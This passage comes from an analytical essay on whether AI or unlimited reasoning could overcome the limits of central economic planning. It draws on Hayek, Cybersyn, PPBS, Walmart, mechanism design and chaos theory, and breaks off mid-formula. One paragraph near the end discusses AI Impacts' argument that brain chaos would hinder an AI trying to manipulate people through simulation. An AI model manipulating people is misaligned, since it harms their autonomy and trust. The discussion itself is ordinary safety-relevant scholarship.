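Computers could even add to planners' workload. Gerovitch reports that the economy's paperwork grew from about 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion in the mid-1980s. The later figure would be about eight documents per person per day, so the definition of a document probably changed between the two counts. Still, a ministry that collects more reports from people with reasons to mislead it has more to process and doesn't necessarily learn more.

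### Chile's telex machines

Chile tried to manage its state industries with far less equipment. By the end of 1971, the government of Salvador Allende, an elected socialist, had taken over the major mining companies and 68 other important firms, and it was struggling to run them. Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design a control system. The system, Cybersyn, had four parts, as Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*. Telex machines would connect the factories to Santiago, statistical software would look for unusual changes in production, a simulator would let officials try out economic policies, and an operations room would bring the information together.

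Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, describes how the system worked. Engineers chose about five important figures for each plant. If one moved out of its normal range, the software was to alert the plant's manager first, and higher officials only if the manager failed to fix the problem within a set time. In practice, according to the engineer who led the Chilean programming team, the results went straight to the corporation's control room. The project used one shared mainframe, and the team moved to a less busy one when delays passed 48 hours. Factories sent their figures once a day, though Beer had promised real-time control. The simulator never got beyond experiments, and the operations room never went into service.

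The telex network was the only part the government used regularly. In October 1972 a strike by some 40,000 truck owners threatened to stop the economy. The government had about 200 loyal trucks. Officials learned from some 2,000 telex messages a day which roads were open and where fuel and materials were short, and they used the trucks well enough for the government to survive the strike. Afterwards they compiled a daily report on the economy from figures that were a few days old, whereas earlier statistics had taken six months. The telex machines relieved a shortage of data, but people still did nearly all the reasoning.

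Flores came to believe that even a finished Cybersyn could not deal with inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices, hoarding or the threat of a coup. The United States was also working to damage the Chilean economy. The government could see some of the trouble coming without a computer. In Allende's first year consumption rose by 11.6% and output by only 7.7%, which could not go on for long, but redistributing income was a large part of what his supporters wanted. The army overthrew Allende in September 1973, ending the project too early for anyone to know how well the complete system would have managed the factories.

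### Programme budgeting in Washington

The United States had more computers than any other country and more economists to use them, and it did not have to fear a coup. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defence, appointed Charles Hitch of RAND as comptroller. Hitch had doubted how far operations research could help with high-level decisions, but he introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS. Officials grouped spending by purpose instead of by armed service, so the Air Force's missiles competed for money with the Navy's missile submarines. They projected the cost of each programme several years ahead and compared different ways of achieving the same purpose. In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the large civilian agencies to do the same. In June 1971 the budget office told them they could stop, but the Pentagon kept a version into the 2020s.

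Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who studied budgets, gave a purely cognitive explanation of the failure in *Budgeting* (1975). He thought PPBS could not work anywhere because it required mental operations beyond the present capacity of people or machines. Allen Schick, in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), blamed how the government had carried it out. Johnson's order gave the agencies little time to prepare, good analysts and data were scarce, and the analysts worked apart from the officials who put the budget together. Schick's explanation fits the civilian agencies better. Most of them never let the analysis decide their budgets, so their experience doesn't show whether anyone could have done the calculation.

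If they had tried harder, they would soon have met a problem that more computing power could not solve. A subsidised school lunch feeds poor children, helps them learn and uses up farm surpluses. Someone with unlimited reasoning ability could estimate all three effects but would still have to decide how much each was worth, and members of Congress who supported the lunches for different reasons did not need to agree on this. The binding limits on PPBS were incentives and politics, made worse by poor data. In defence, McNamara could at least order the services to take part, and the analysts could draw on a decade of RAND's work.

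### Cookies and superstores

Companies had more success with central planning. Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, built a system in the 1980s that forecast customer traffic and told each store when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) quotes Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, saying that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan", and uses the case to support a formal model in which better AI favours central control.

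Walmart did the same on a much larger scale. From 1987 a private satellite network linked every store to headquarters in Arkansas, where staff could see each item's sales as they happened. By 1991 a program was writing replenishment orders for each store and sharing live sales data with suppliers. Central buyers, not store managers, decided what each store stocked and how much.

Before these systems existed, no head office could have collected the figures for an hourly baking schedule for hundreds of shops in time, or worked out the schedule. Computing and data were the binding limits in this case, and technology eased both enough to change who made the decisions.

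Walmart and the L'vov television plant both used computers to keep stock in line with need. The CIA's contractor pointed out that Western inventory programs are designed for firms that can place an order whenever conditions change. Walmart could do this but L'vov could not, so Walmart's computers would not have brought L'vov its parts any sooner. Walmart's tills also recorded sales whether or not the store manager wanted head office to know, whereas a Soviet ministry depended on what managers chose to report.

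Retailers also have an easier problem than governments. Their owners mostly agree that they want profit, and a customer who dislikes the cookies can go elsewhere. Walmart buys its goods and labour at prices set largely in markets that it does not plan, so its success is little evidence that anyone could plan those markets too. Good scheduling did not keep Mrs. Fields from the strategic mistake of expanding too fast, and the company had to close many stores in the late 1980s. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose these companies to illustrate a trend towards central control and did not compare them with chains whose central systems failed. They add that independent single-store retailers' share of sales and employment fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007, but cheap bulk buying, rather than planning software, could explain much of that decline.

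### Going to the moon

Governments can also carry out large plans. In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a person on the moon by the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969 for about 25 billion dollars. In *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975), the political scientist Paul Schulman used the space programme to argue that incrementalism does not account for a class of policies. Some goals, such as a moon landing, are indivisible, so spending half the money does not achieve half the goal. Such a policy needs a large commitment before it produces anything, and Schulman thought it could not remain stable at a middle size but had to either grow or decay. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, and in 1970 the agency cancelled the last three planned landings.

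Schulman was right that governments sometimes take very big steps, but that does not mean they plan them synoptically. Nobody ranked the moon landing against every other use of the money. Kennedy chose it largely to beat the Soviet Union, and NASA's engineers took the goal as given. Much of their work within the programme was incremental and proceeded by trial and error. The Mercury flights put single astronauts into space, Gemini crews practised docking, and NASA redesigned the Apollo spacecraft after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967.

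Apollo could be planned because the physics was well understood and the results were easy to check; its size had little to do with it. Newton's laws had described the moon's motion for centuries, and the moon's orbit would not change in response to NASA's plans. Engineers could test an engine on the ground and learn within minutes whether it worked, and everyone could tell whether the astronauts had landed and come home. NASA needed computers to calculate trajectories and guide the craft, but they were useful because this knowledge and these measurements were available. The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could reach the moon did so badly with the problems of its inner cities. In the cities, people disagreed about what they wanted, and nobody knew which programmes would work.

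A large plan can succeed among people too if the goal is clear enough. The World Health Organization's intensified campaign against smallpox began in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Nearly everyone agreed on the goal, a good vaccine existed, and the virus had no animal host. Even so, the campaign changed its original plan. Health workers relied less on mass vaccination once they found they could stop an outbreak by tracing cases and vaccinating the people around them.

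### Why budgets creep and then jump

Famous cases are a poor guide to what governments usually do, so political scientists have also studied thousands of ordinary budget decisions. Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and their colleagues calculated the yearly inflation-adjusted change in US budget authority, the money Congress allows agencies to commit, for each category of spending from 1947 on. They found a great many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and far more huge ones than a bell curve would have. The changes should roughly follow a bell curve if officials adjust every programme smoothly to many separate pieces of news.

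Their main measure of this pattern is kurtosis. If *c* is a yearly change and *m* the average change, then

kurtosis = average of (c − m)⁴ ÷ [average of (c − m)²]².

Kurtosis gives extreme changes a lot of weight because it uses the fourth power of each change's distance from the average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a more sharply peaked curve called the double exponential has a kurtosis of 6. If both have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a change more than 40 points from the average occurs about 6 times in 100,000 under the bell curve and about 350 times under the double exponential. Changes of less than 5 points either way are also more common under the double exponential, making up 51% of the total compared with 38% under the bell curve.

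The pattern could come from limited attention, if officials ignore most problems until one becomes too big to miss. It could also come from institutional friction, the votes, vetoes and negotiations that stand between noticing a problem and acting on it. To tell these apart, Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen compared 15 sets of data in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003), from election results and stock-market returns to government budgets. All had a higher kurtosis than a bell curve, and it tended to be higher where acting was harder, with the highest values for budgets. People in the stock market and in Congress have much the same cognitive limits, which suggests that the difference comes from institutions. In 2009 Jones, Baumgartner and a larger group found similar budget patterns in several other Western democracies. The differences between countries matched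 the amount of friction their institutions were likely to create.

The stock market is harder to interpret. Traders face little friction, so its high kurtosis may reflect limited attention, but wars and bank failures also arrive suddenly, and even a perfectly attentive trader would react to them at once. Nor can we identify the cause from budget figures alone. Suppose the need for a programme grows by 2 points a year and its budget moves only when the gap reaches 10. The budget stays flat for four years and jumps in the fifth. This pattern would be the same whether nobody had noticed the gap until then or a committee chairman had blocked every earlier proposal. Only other records, such as hearings or internal memos, would show which had happened. An AI that watched every programme could help a great deal if nobody had noticed the gap, but hardly at all if the chairman had blocked the proposals.

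In a 2015 review of Lindblom's theory, Bendor judged that the evidence for its two main supports, the cognitive constraints on individuals and the effect of conflicting preferences on policy, had grown since 1959. His review therefore does not support a single-cause explanation. He also found that Lindblom's step-by-step methods now thrive in computer science and operations research, often combined with the optimisation that Lindblom associated with comprehensive planning. Bendor advises problem-solvers to mix such methods freely, according to Clausen's *Jonathan Bendor* (2015).

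So small steps remained useful after computers arrived, and programmers adopted them for problems too large to search completely. But a program can try a million small changes in a second and discard the bad ones before they affect anyone. A government may need a year to see what one change does, and people have to live with the result in the meantime.

### How much the cases can prove

We cannot use these cases to estimate what share of planning failures is cognitive. Governments did not get computers at random, the Soviet Union and Walmart differed in wealth, ownership, equipment and much else, and people remember these cases partly because they ended dramatically. The cases do support narrower conclusions, because in some of them we can follow the cause step by step. At L'vov the system worked, but the parts still came late and the lost time hardly changed, which is good evidence that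 deliveries were the binding limit in that factory.

The larger weakness of this evidence is that the computers of the time improved only one kind of reasoning. They could add up the figures in a plan, but they couldn't read a manager's letters for signs of padding, suggest a rule that rewarded honest requests, or draft a compromise between two ministries. A modern AI can attempt all of these. We can therefore learn a good deal about faster arithmetic from the Soviet planners' experience, but much less about better judgement. It does suggest one obstacle that better judgement would have faced, since someone would still have had to persuade the ministry to adopt the new rule.

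## Can a smarter planner get the missing information?

A planner with enough computing power could solve the equations of a linear economy if someone supplied complete and correct data. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody can supply such data. He accepted that if we knew everyone's preferences and every available resource and technique, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. But this knowledge is scattered among people in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict each other. In his view, an economist who assumes that one mind has all of it leaves out the problem that needs solving.

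### Hayek's argument

Everyone plans, so Hayek took the dispute to be about whether a single authority should plan the whole economy or many people should each plan their own part. He thought the better arrangement was the one that made fuller use of what people already know. A committee of experts may well have the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Nearly everyone knows a few things of this kind that nobody else does.

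Hayek next argued that planners could collect the facts once and stick to their plan only if conditions stayed the same. He thought economists underestimated how much conditions change because they looked at totals. A national total can look steady for years because managers make new arrangements every day, such as finding another supplier when one fails to deliver. To produce the total, a statistician also has to lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine whether a particular factory can use them. Hayek concluded that a planner who relied on statistics would have to leave decisions that depend on these details to the "man on the spot".

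The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, but Hayek thought such a person could learn what he needed from prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. People who use tin use less of it, people who make substitutes produce more, and hardly any of them know what happened. Hayek claimed that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, though not that the result is perfect.

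The "missing information" in this argument can be of four kinds. Some is scattered. For example, a mill across town might have cheap flour that a baker hasn't heard about. Some is tacit, such as the baker's ability to feel when dough is ready without being able to explain how. Some is hidden, as when a branch manager asks head office for more flour than the branch needs. And some is information nobody has, such as whether customers would like a loaf that hasn't been baked yet. Unlimited reasoning would help head office with all four, but with some more than others.

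### Scattered facts

Head office will learn about the flour at the mill only if somebody reports it or the records contain some trace of it, so scattered facts are mostly an environmental limit. Technology has eased this limit a great deal, for example when Walmart connected its tills to headquarters.

A better reasoner would also learn more from the same reports. If the price of tin rises while sales fall, supply has probably shrunk, and if both rise, demand has probably grown. Nobody could tell which had happened from the price alone. A can maker can ignore the difference, but it matters to someone deciding whether to open a new mine, because a shortage caused by a strike at an existing mine may end next month. A planner could draw many such inferences from market prices and quantities, but would lose this data by abolishing the market.

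Supporters of planning reply that markets need a lot of communication too. In *Hayek and planning*, Cockshott (1996) reported that, by his and Cottrell's estimates, a planned economy would have to transmit much less information than a market, because firms in a market write each other so many letters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a similar point about the inside of a firm. If each of 1,000 branches sends messages to all the others, there are 999,000 channels, but connecting every branch to headquarters takes only 1,000. Real firms deal with only a few others, so the saving would be smaller in practice. Sending fewer messages also helps little if the baker can't put the important information into words or has a reason to lie about it.

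### Knowledge people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who meets a business owner about extending a loan and senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from their earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues if head office asked. In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (translated 2002), Hayek likewise described useful skill as largely an ability to notice certain conditions, and doubted that people could report it to a government agency.

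Unlimited reasoning can't recover a skill that has left no trace, but cameras and computers can record people using skills they can't describe. Polanyi thought that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill. Engineers have since built self-driving cars, which they improve using data from whole fleets. Once someone has recorded enough skilled behaviour, finding the pattern behind it is a problem for reasoning, so recording turns an environmental limit into a largely cognitive one. Carruthers (2022), in *Information and Markets*, similarly argues that the boundary between tacit and formal knowledge moves as information technology spreads.

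Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give three kinds of evidence that AI is moving this boundary. It makes written knowledge easier to find, for example by reading scanned archives. It learns skills from recordings of experts at work, including transcripts and eye movements. It also finds patterns that no person could have listed, such as those used to predict protein shapes or detect fraud.

Their best evidence about ordinary work is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. An AI system trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, suggested replies to the others. Agents with the system resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced gained most. So some of what the best agents knew passed to other people without anyone writing it down as rules. But these agents worked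 by typing, so nearly everything they did was already recorded, unlike the work of a baker or a nurse.

The Cosmos Institute objects that somebody always decides what to record. A bank may keep the transcript of the loan meeting but not the handshake, and that choice depends on the same kind of judgement the bank hoped to replace. This criticism is fair for a system that learns from loan files, but weaker for one that learns from video of the whole meeting. The Institute also argues that a machine lacks the manager's stake in the outcome. But head office doesn't need to share her experience to predict which borrowers will default. It can check a model's predictions against what borrowers later do, although it will never learn whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

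The AI company Thinking Machines sided with Hayek in July 2026. In a *Wall Street Journal* passage reprinted by the blogger DBx (2026), the company wrote that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", not because of insufficient intelligence. Hitzig, who listed OpenAI among her affiliations when presenting her work with Brynjolfsson, thinks AI makes much of this knowledge transferable.

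### When headquarters should decide

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model treats transferring knowledge and processing it as separate problems. Take, for example, a chain of cafés with a headquarters and local managers. Before the cafés open, everyone puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they divide the proceeds according to what each would add to the various groups they could join. A manager who owns a café could earn something without headquarters, and so can demand a larger share and has more reason to make the effort. If headquarters owns the cafés, it gains more from its own effort and can coordinate them, but the managers could earn nothing without it and so have less reason to make theirs.

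Proposition 2 covers the case where local knowledge can't be transferred. Headquarters can own the ovens, but they are useless without the manager who knows the customers. Owning a second café doesn't help headquarters in its dealings with the first manager either, because the second manager's knowledge is missing. Central ownership therefore gives headquarters no more reason to make an effort, and it gives the managers less reason to. The chain does better when the managers own their cafés, and more processing power at headquarters doesn't change this.

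Proposition 3 assumes that headquarters can acquire the knowledge, but can process only *K* of the *N* cafés. Let *λ* be the number by which coordination multiplies the value of effort, and *α* the share of that value, before any such gain, that a manager could obtain alone. Central ownership is certain to do better if

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

The fraction *N*/*K* appears because only *K* cafés gain from coordination, while all *N* managers lose their fallback. With ten cafés and *α* = 0.5, the term in square brackets is 1 + 0.5 × 11/9, or about 1.61. If headquarters can process only two cafés, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 5 × 1.61, or about 8.1, to guarantee that central ownership does better. If it can process five, the threshold is about 3.2, and if it can process all ten, about 1.6. Below the threshold, either arrangement may do better.

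Under the unlimited-reasoning test, a small *K* is a cognitive limit, because unlimited reasoning would let headquarters process every café. Knowledge that can't be transferred is an environmental limit, because Proposition 2 would still apply however well headquarters could reason. AI can ease both limits, but easing the second requires access to the cafés' records as well as intelligence.

The numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave for later research whether firms that adopt AI take decisions away from local managers. They also acknowledge that the model makes a strong simplification by assuming a café gets the full benefit of coordination however many others headquarters coordinates it with. The model covers only one round. In a real chain, tastes change, so headquarters would need fresh knowledge next year from managers who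 would have less reason to acquire it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions local:

- People are still better at some physical and social tasks, and at rare cases with little data, such as unusual diseases.
- Messages take time, which matters to a trading program that has milliseconds to act and to a rover on Mars.
- Even AI systems can't write contracts that cover every situation, so those on the spot may need the authority to act.
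- Privacy and competition laws may prevent a firm from pooling data.
- People may insist on a human judge or pilot.

They expect the technical exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but think local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent times.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their chapter, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well move knowledge from the center to local operators. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while the local work follows a manual. A restaurant owner whose AI can forecast demand and manage stock may no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, so powerful systems would not be limited to headquarters. He cites a field experiment on product innovation in which individuals with AI did as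 well as teams without it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own formula gives Goldfarb's objection some support. If AI lets managers obtain all the value of their effort on their own, *α* rises from 0.5 to 1, and the threshold for a headquarters that can process all ten cafés rises from 1.6 to 2.2. The customer-support study fits Goldfarb's account at least as well as theirs, since the best agents' knowledge went to other agents, who kept answering the customers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that transferable knowledge can favour decentralisation, but think central control will still work better where branches depend heavily on each other. Goldfarb also seems right to question drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms, since a café chain, like Walmart, buys its supplies at market prices and its managers can resign.

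### Reasons to lie

Nobody in the café model lies about what they know. Gogoll (2026) points out in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that the usual economic theory of hidden information assumes people could share it under the right contract, whereas they may be unable to share tacit knowledge even if everyone wants to. So better rules should help most with the facts that people hide.

A smarter planner can't always get the missing information. Suppose one factory needs 80 tonnes of steel and another needs 100, and both ask for 100. If their records look the same, the planner can't work out which one is lying, however well it reasons. It can send inspectors. If 20 extra tonnes are worth 20 to a manager and inspectors check one request in ten, padding a request gains the manager 20 nine times out of ten, or 18 on average. To deter this, the fine has to be more than 180. If inspectors check half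 the requests, a fine of just over 20 is enough. A clever planner can choose better whom to inspect, but still needs either many inspectors or the authority to impose very large fines.

Some rules give people a reason to be honest without any inspectors. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidders have no reason to lie if the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Say a spare generator is worth 10 to one factory and 7 to another. If both bid honestly, the first gets it for 7. The second could win by bidding 11, but would then pay 10 for something worth 7. The planner doesn't need to know either value in advance. Theodore Groves and Edward Clarke extended the idea to other kinds of decisions. A planner with unlimited reasoning would think of every such rule, so the difficulty of getting hidden information is partly cognitive. But the two factories could agree that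 only one of them will bid, and that factory would get the generator for nothing. And a manager whose losses the ministry always covers has little reason to care about the price.

Clever rules can't solve the whole problem, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. If either may refuse to take part and nobody subsidises the trade, no rule can guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain, except in special cases, such as when everyone knows that the buyer values the item more. In the standard example, each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A planner who knew both values could achieve an average gain of 1/6, while the best possible rule achieves 9/64, about 84% of that. The missing 16% is a purely environmental limit, since no planner, however intelligent, and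 no market can recover it under those conditions. A planner could recover it by forcing people to take part or by paying a subsidy.

### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero tested a planner against two markets in computer-generated economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner received slightly inaccurate figures for demand and calculated how much each sector should produce. In the markets, firms responded to prices over ten rounds, and the stronger market also had smoother prices and larger reserves. A separate program scored the results on eleven kinds of loss, from unmet essential needs to administrative costs. In five economies held out from the first set, the planner's mean loss was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the stronger market and 0.31 for the ordinary one. The planner also had the lowest loss in all ten of the original economies.

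Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is better, because the design favours the planner in several ways. The planner uses the table of which products go into which others, but the firms never have to buy their inputs. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, which left 61 of the 150 sectors in a typical economy with no firm, and new firms can't enter. The planner follows a rule that protects supplies of essential goods, which the scoring rewards, and the markets have no such rule. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Four of the five held-out economies come from the same families as the original ten, so they were not a severe test. He ran another hundred economies and the planner won in all of them, but those runs had the same bias, so they can't correct for it.

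The planner's most important advantage, for Hayek's argument, is its information. The program gives the planner the true capacity of every sector and an average of hidden local facts, so its estimates of demand are off by only about 3%. Most of the problem Hayek described is therefore solved before the contest starts. The contest is better evidence about what a planner could do with good data than about whether a planner could get that data.

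The simulation does test lying, by having 1,500 simulated participants exaggerate their needs by 15% to 140%. Lying made them worse off on average, and audits caught 91% of the lies. But Fernández Salguero designed the penalty to grow quickly with the size of the lie, and explains that this is not a true Groves rule. The test also has everyone lie at once, when it should check whether one participant could gain by lying while the rest are honest. Nobody can corrupt the auditors, and their estimates of each participant's needs are so close to the truth that a planner would hardly need to ask for reports.

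### Facts that do not exist yet

By 1968 Hayek was arguing that much of the information a planner needs doesn't exist until people compete, so collecting data faster wouldn't help. We hold a race because we don't know who will win. In the same way, he thought, firms have to compete before anyone can find out which goods are scarce and how much they are worth.

Austrian economists, who work in the tradition of Mises and Hayek, have developed this into their main reply to claims about AI. In *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, Kirzner set out to extend Hayek's argument, stressing the entrepreneur's alertness to opportunities that others overlook. In a story of his that the Cosmos Institute retells, a mother with a crying child pays a salesman five dollars for a toy, then finds it is only marbles in a clear plastic container. She had marbles in the kitchen and could have made the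 toy for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not seen what she could do with them.

However, the mother's problem was cognitive by the unlimited-reasoning test, because a planner that considers every option anyone could think of would have considered the marbles. Alertness may be hard to program, but it is a way of using information, so it gives no reason to expect that better reasoners couldn't match it.

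The Cosmos Institute's other example, the Sony Walkman, is harder for a planner. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched it in 1979 despite opposition within the company and surveys that found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The essay argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed. But Morita got the idea from seeing drivers play music and beachgoers carry bulky stereos with them, and a planner could have noticed that too. Neither could have known before the launch that the Walkman would sell.

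Buchanan argues in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* that people form their preferences as they choose, rather than starting with a fixed set that the market reveals. Even an omniscient designer, he says, could not work out in advance what they would buy, unless they have no free will. This objection to planning is too broad, because a planner can often do well without predicting any particular person's choice. The computer at Mrs. Fields forecast how many customers would come each hour without predicting who they would be. Buchanan's argument is stronger for a new product, because there are no earlier choices from which to estimate an average.

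A planner also has to decide which products are worth the resources they use. Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, argues that people create economic data by judging what they would give up for what, and that a machine with no preferences of its own can't make these judgements for them. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* argues more specifically that a planner without markets wouldn't know what each resource would have been worth in its next best use. Suppose two builders bid 300 and 250 for the same crane. Everyone learns from the bids roughly what the second builder's project was worth, which nobody would learn if a ministry simply gave the crane to the first builder.

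The same preprint claims that AI models only compress what markets have already produced and can't generate new knowledge of this kind. That would be wrong as a general claim about AI, because the 3-SAT algorithm that AI systems found in October 2026 was not in anyone's records. But a computer can check a proof, while testing a new product takes customers, and a meaningful bid for a crane has to come from a builder with something to lose.

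The strongest answer to the Austrians is that a central planner doesn't have to know any of this in advance, because it can run the discovery procedure itself. It could offer a new product in a few towns, let consumers choose freely, and expand production if the product sells. It could auction cranes among its own departments. If it had better ideas about what to try, it would waste fewer trials than the market does. Hayek said it was unfair to compare the market with an ideal that nobody knows how to reach, rather than with the other methods available. By the same standard, a planner needs only to make discoveries using fewer resources than competing firms do, and Hayek conceded that competition uses a lot of them. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay adds that the Austrian arguments rule out planning everything from one centre, but not a society far more centralised than today's.

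This answer works better for consumer goods than for cranes. Consumers in a trial spend their own money, so their choices show what they value. A department head who bids with the planner's money loses little by bidding too much, so the planner still has trouble getting honest reports. The planner could give department heads a share of the profits and losses, but that would hand much of the planning back to them. Trials also take time, and even unlimited reasoning would not shorten them. And a planner that tries something, watches what people do and then adjusts is working much as Lindblom's administrator did, with better ideas about what to try next, rather than planning synoptically.

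## Does chaos set a ceiling on foresight?

In a chaotic system, small errors in the data grow quickly, so even a planner with good data and unlimited reasoning could fail to see far ahead. Two copies of the system that start out almost alike soon behave quite differently, even if the rules are simple and the planner knows them perfectly. Physicists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

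### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used pinball to show how fast errors can grow. His simplified machine has three disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm and is at least 5 cm from the next. The ball bounces off a disk at the same angle at which it hits.

Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, the directions its surface faces at the two points of impact differ by at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. Here 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 5.

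An error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in 12 bounces. That makes it 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk. If the predicted ball hits the middle of the disk, the real one may miss it.

Better measurement helps surprisingly little. If errors grow exactly fivefold, the number of bounces before a starting error *d* reaches a size *D* is

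N = log(D/d) / log 5.

With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error reaches 2 cm after 3.3 bounces. With one a million times better, accurate to the width of an atom, the error reaches 2 cm after 11.9 bounces. The improvement adds log(1,000,000)/log 5, or about 8.6 bounces, and a further millionfold improvement would add only another 8.6.

Heninger took the size of an atom as the smallest possible starting error because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. That limit is too strict for a heavy ball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle allows a starting error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would give about 22 predictable bounces instead of 12. But no real disk is that smooth, and the exact limit matters less than one might expect because the number of predictable bounces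 grows only logarithmically as the starting error shrinks.

By the unlimited-reasoning test, this limit is environmental. Better reasoning could help a player use the camera's picture to predict the first three bounces, but not the fourth, because the picture doesn't contain enough information to predict it.

Nobody can predict a long run of bounces in pinball, but this hardly limits good players' scores. As Heninger acknowledged, professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back, so they largely avoid the disks. In the comments on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the forum version of the post, one reader quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

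A player who could intervene often enough wouldn't even need to avoid the disks. If a magnet could nudge the ball after every bounce to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre by the next bounce. The magnet could then correct it again and keep the ball bouncing indefinitely. If the magnet worked only after every fourth bounce, the error would reach 6 cm and the ball would be lost. Another commenter observes that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. Governments often have none of the three. An administrator who learns of a rise in inflation two months late, like a player whose magnet works only every fourth bounce, can respond only after the error has had time to grow.

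### Any intelligence at all

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits every possible intelligence, however much computing power and memory it has. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson reply that even if the world follows exact laws, no one can measure it exactly, and in a chaotic system approximate measurements soon stop giving even approximate forecasts. They conclude that intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever a system is chaotic.

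Even when a system is chaotic, one can often predict its statistics, such as how often a pinball will hit each disk over a thousand games. But this kind of forecast can also fail if the statistics drift unpredictably, or if the system can settle into several different patterns depending on how it starts.

Heninger and Johnson claim only that chaos sets a ceiling on planning. Some people object that if chaos made planning hopeless for an AI, it would make it hopeless for people too, and people plan all the time. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos rules out superhuman planning, but it doesn't count against a ceiling. The practical question is how far below that ceiling people are. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, people are far from perfect at chess, and in pinball nobody can plan past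 a few bounces. No one has shown that governing is mostly like pinball, or that people have already found most of the regularities that would help them govern. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, which AI Impacts thinks is unlikely.

Heninger and Johnson use the human brain as their example of something people care about. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews brain experiments at several scales. Single neurons can fire regularly or chaotically. When researchers flashed a light at a retina more than 9 times a second, its response repeated only every second flash. Above 12 flashes a second it repeated every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. Scientists disagree about whether the irregular activity in whole-brain recordings is chaos or noise, except in special cases such as epileptic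 seizures, which are clearly chaotic.

From this evidence AI Impacts infers that even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second wherever the brain behaves chaotically. This would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people, because it couldn't rehearse a conversation on an accurate simulation of the person. But the inference is weak when applied to behaviour. A commuter will still catch the 8:15 train most mornings even if their neurons are unpredictable a second ahead, and salespeople and fraudsters manipulate people without simulating their brains. AI Impacts agrees that some behaviour is predictable long in advance. As a check, it proposes looking at the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but it had not yet done so.

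### Two weeks of weather

A weather forecast can fail because the model is wrong, for instance about how clouds form, or because small errors in the starting conditions have grown too large for the forecast to be useful. Better methods reduce the errors in the model. But if the growth of small errors limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted, that limit is a property of the atmosphere, and no method can remove it.

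For simple chaotic systems, the length of a useful forecast is

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

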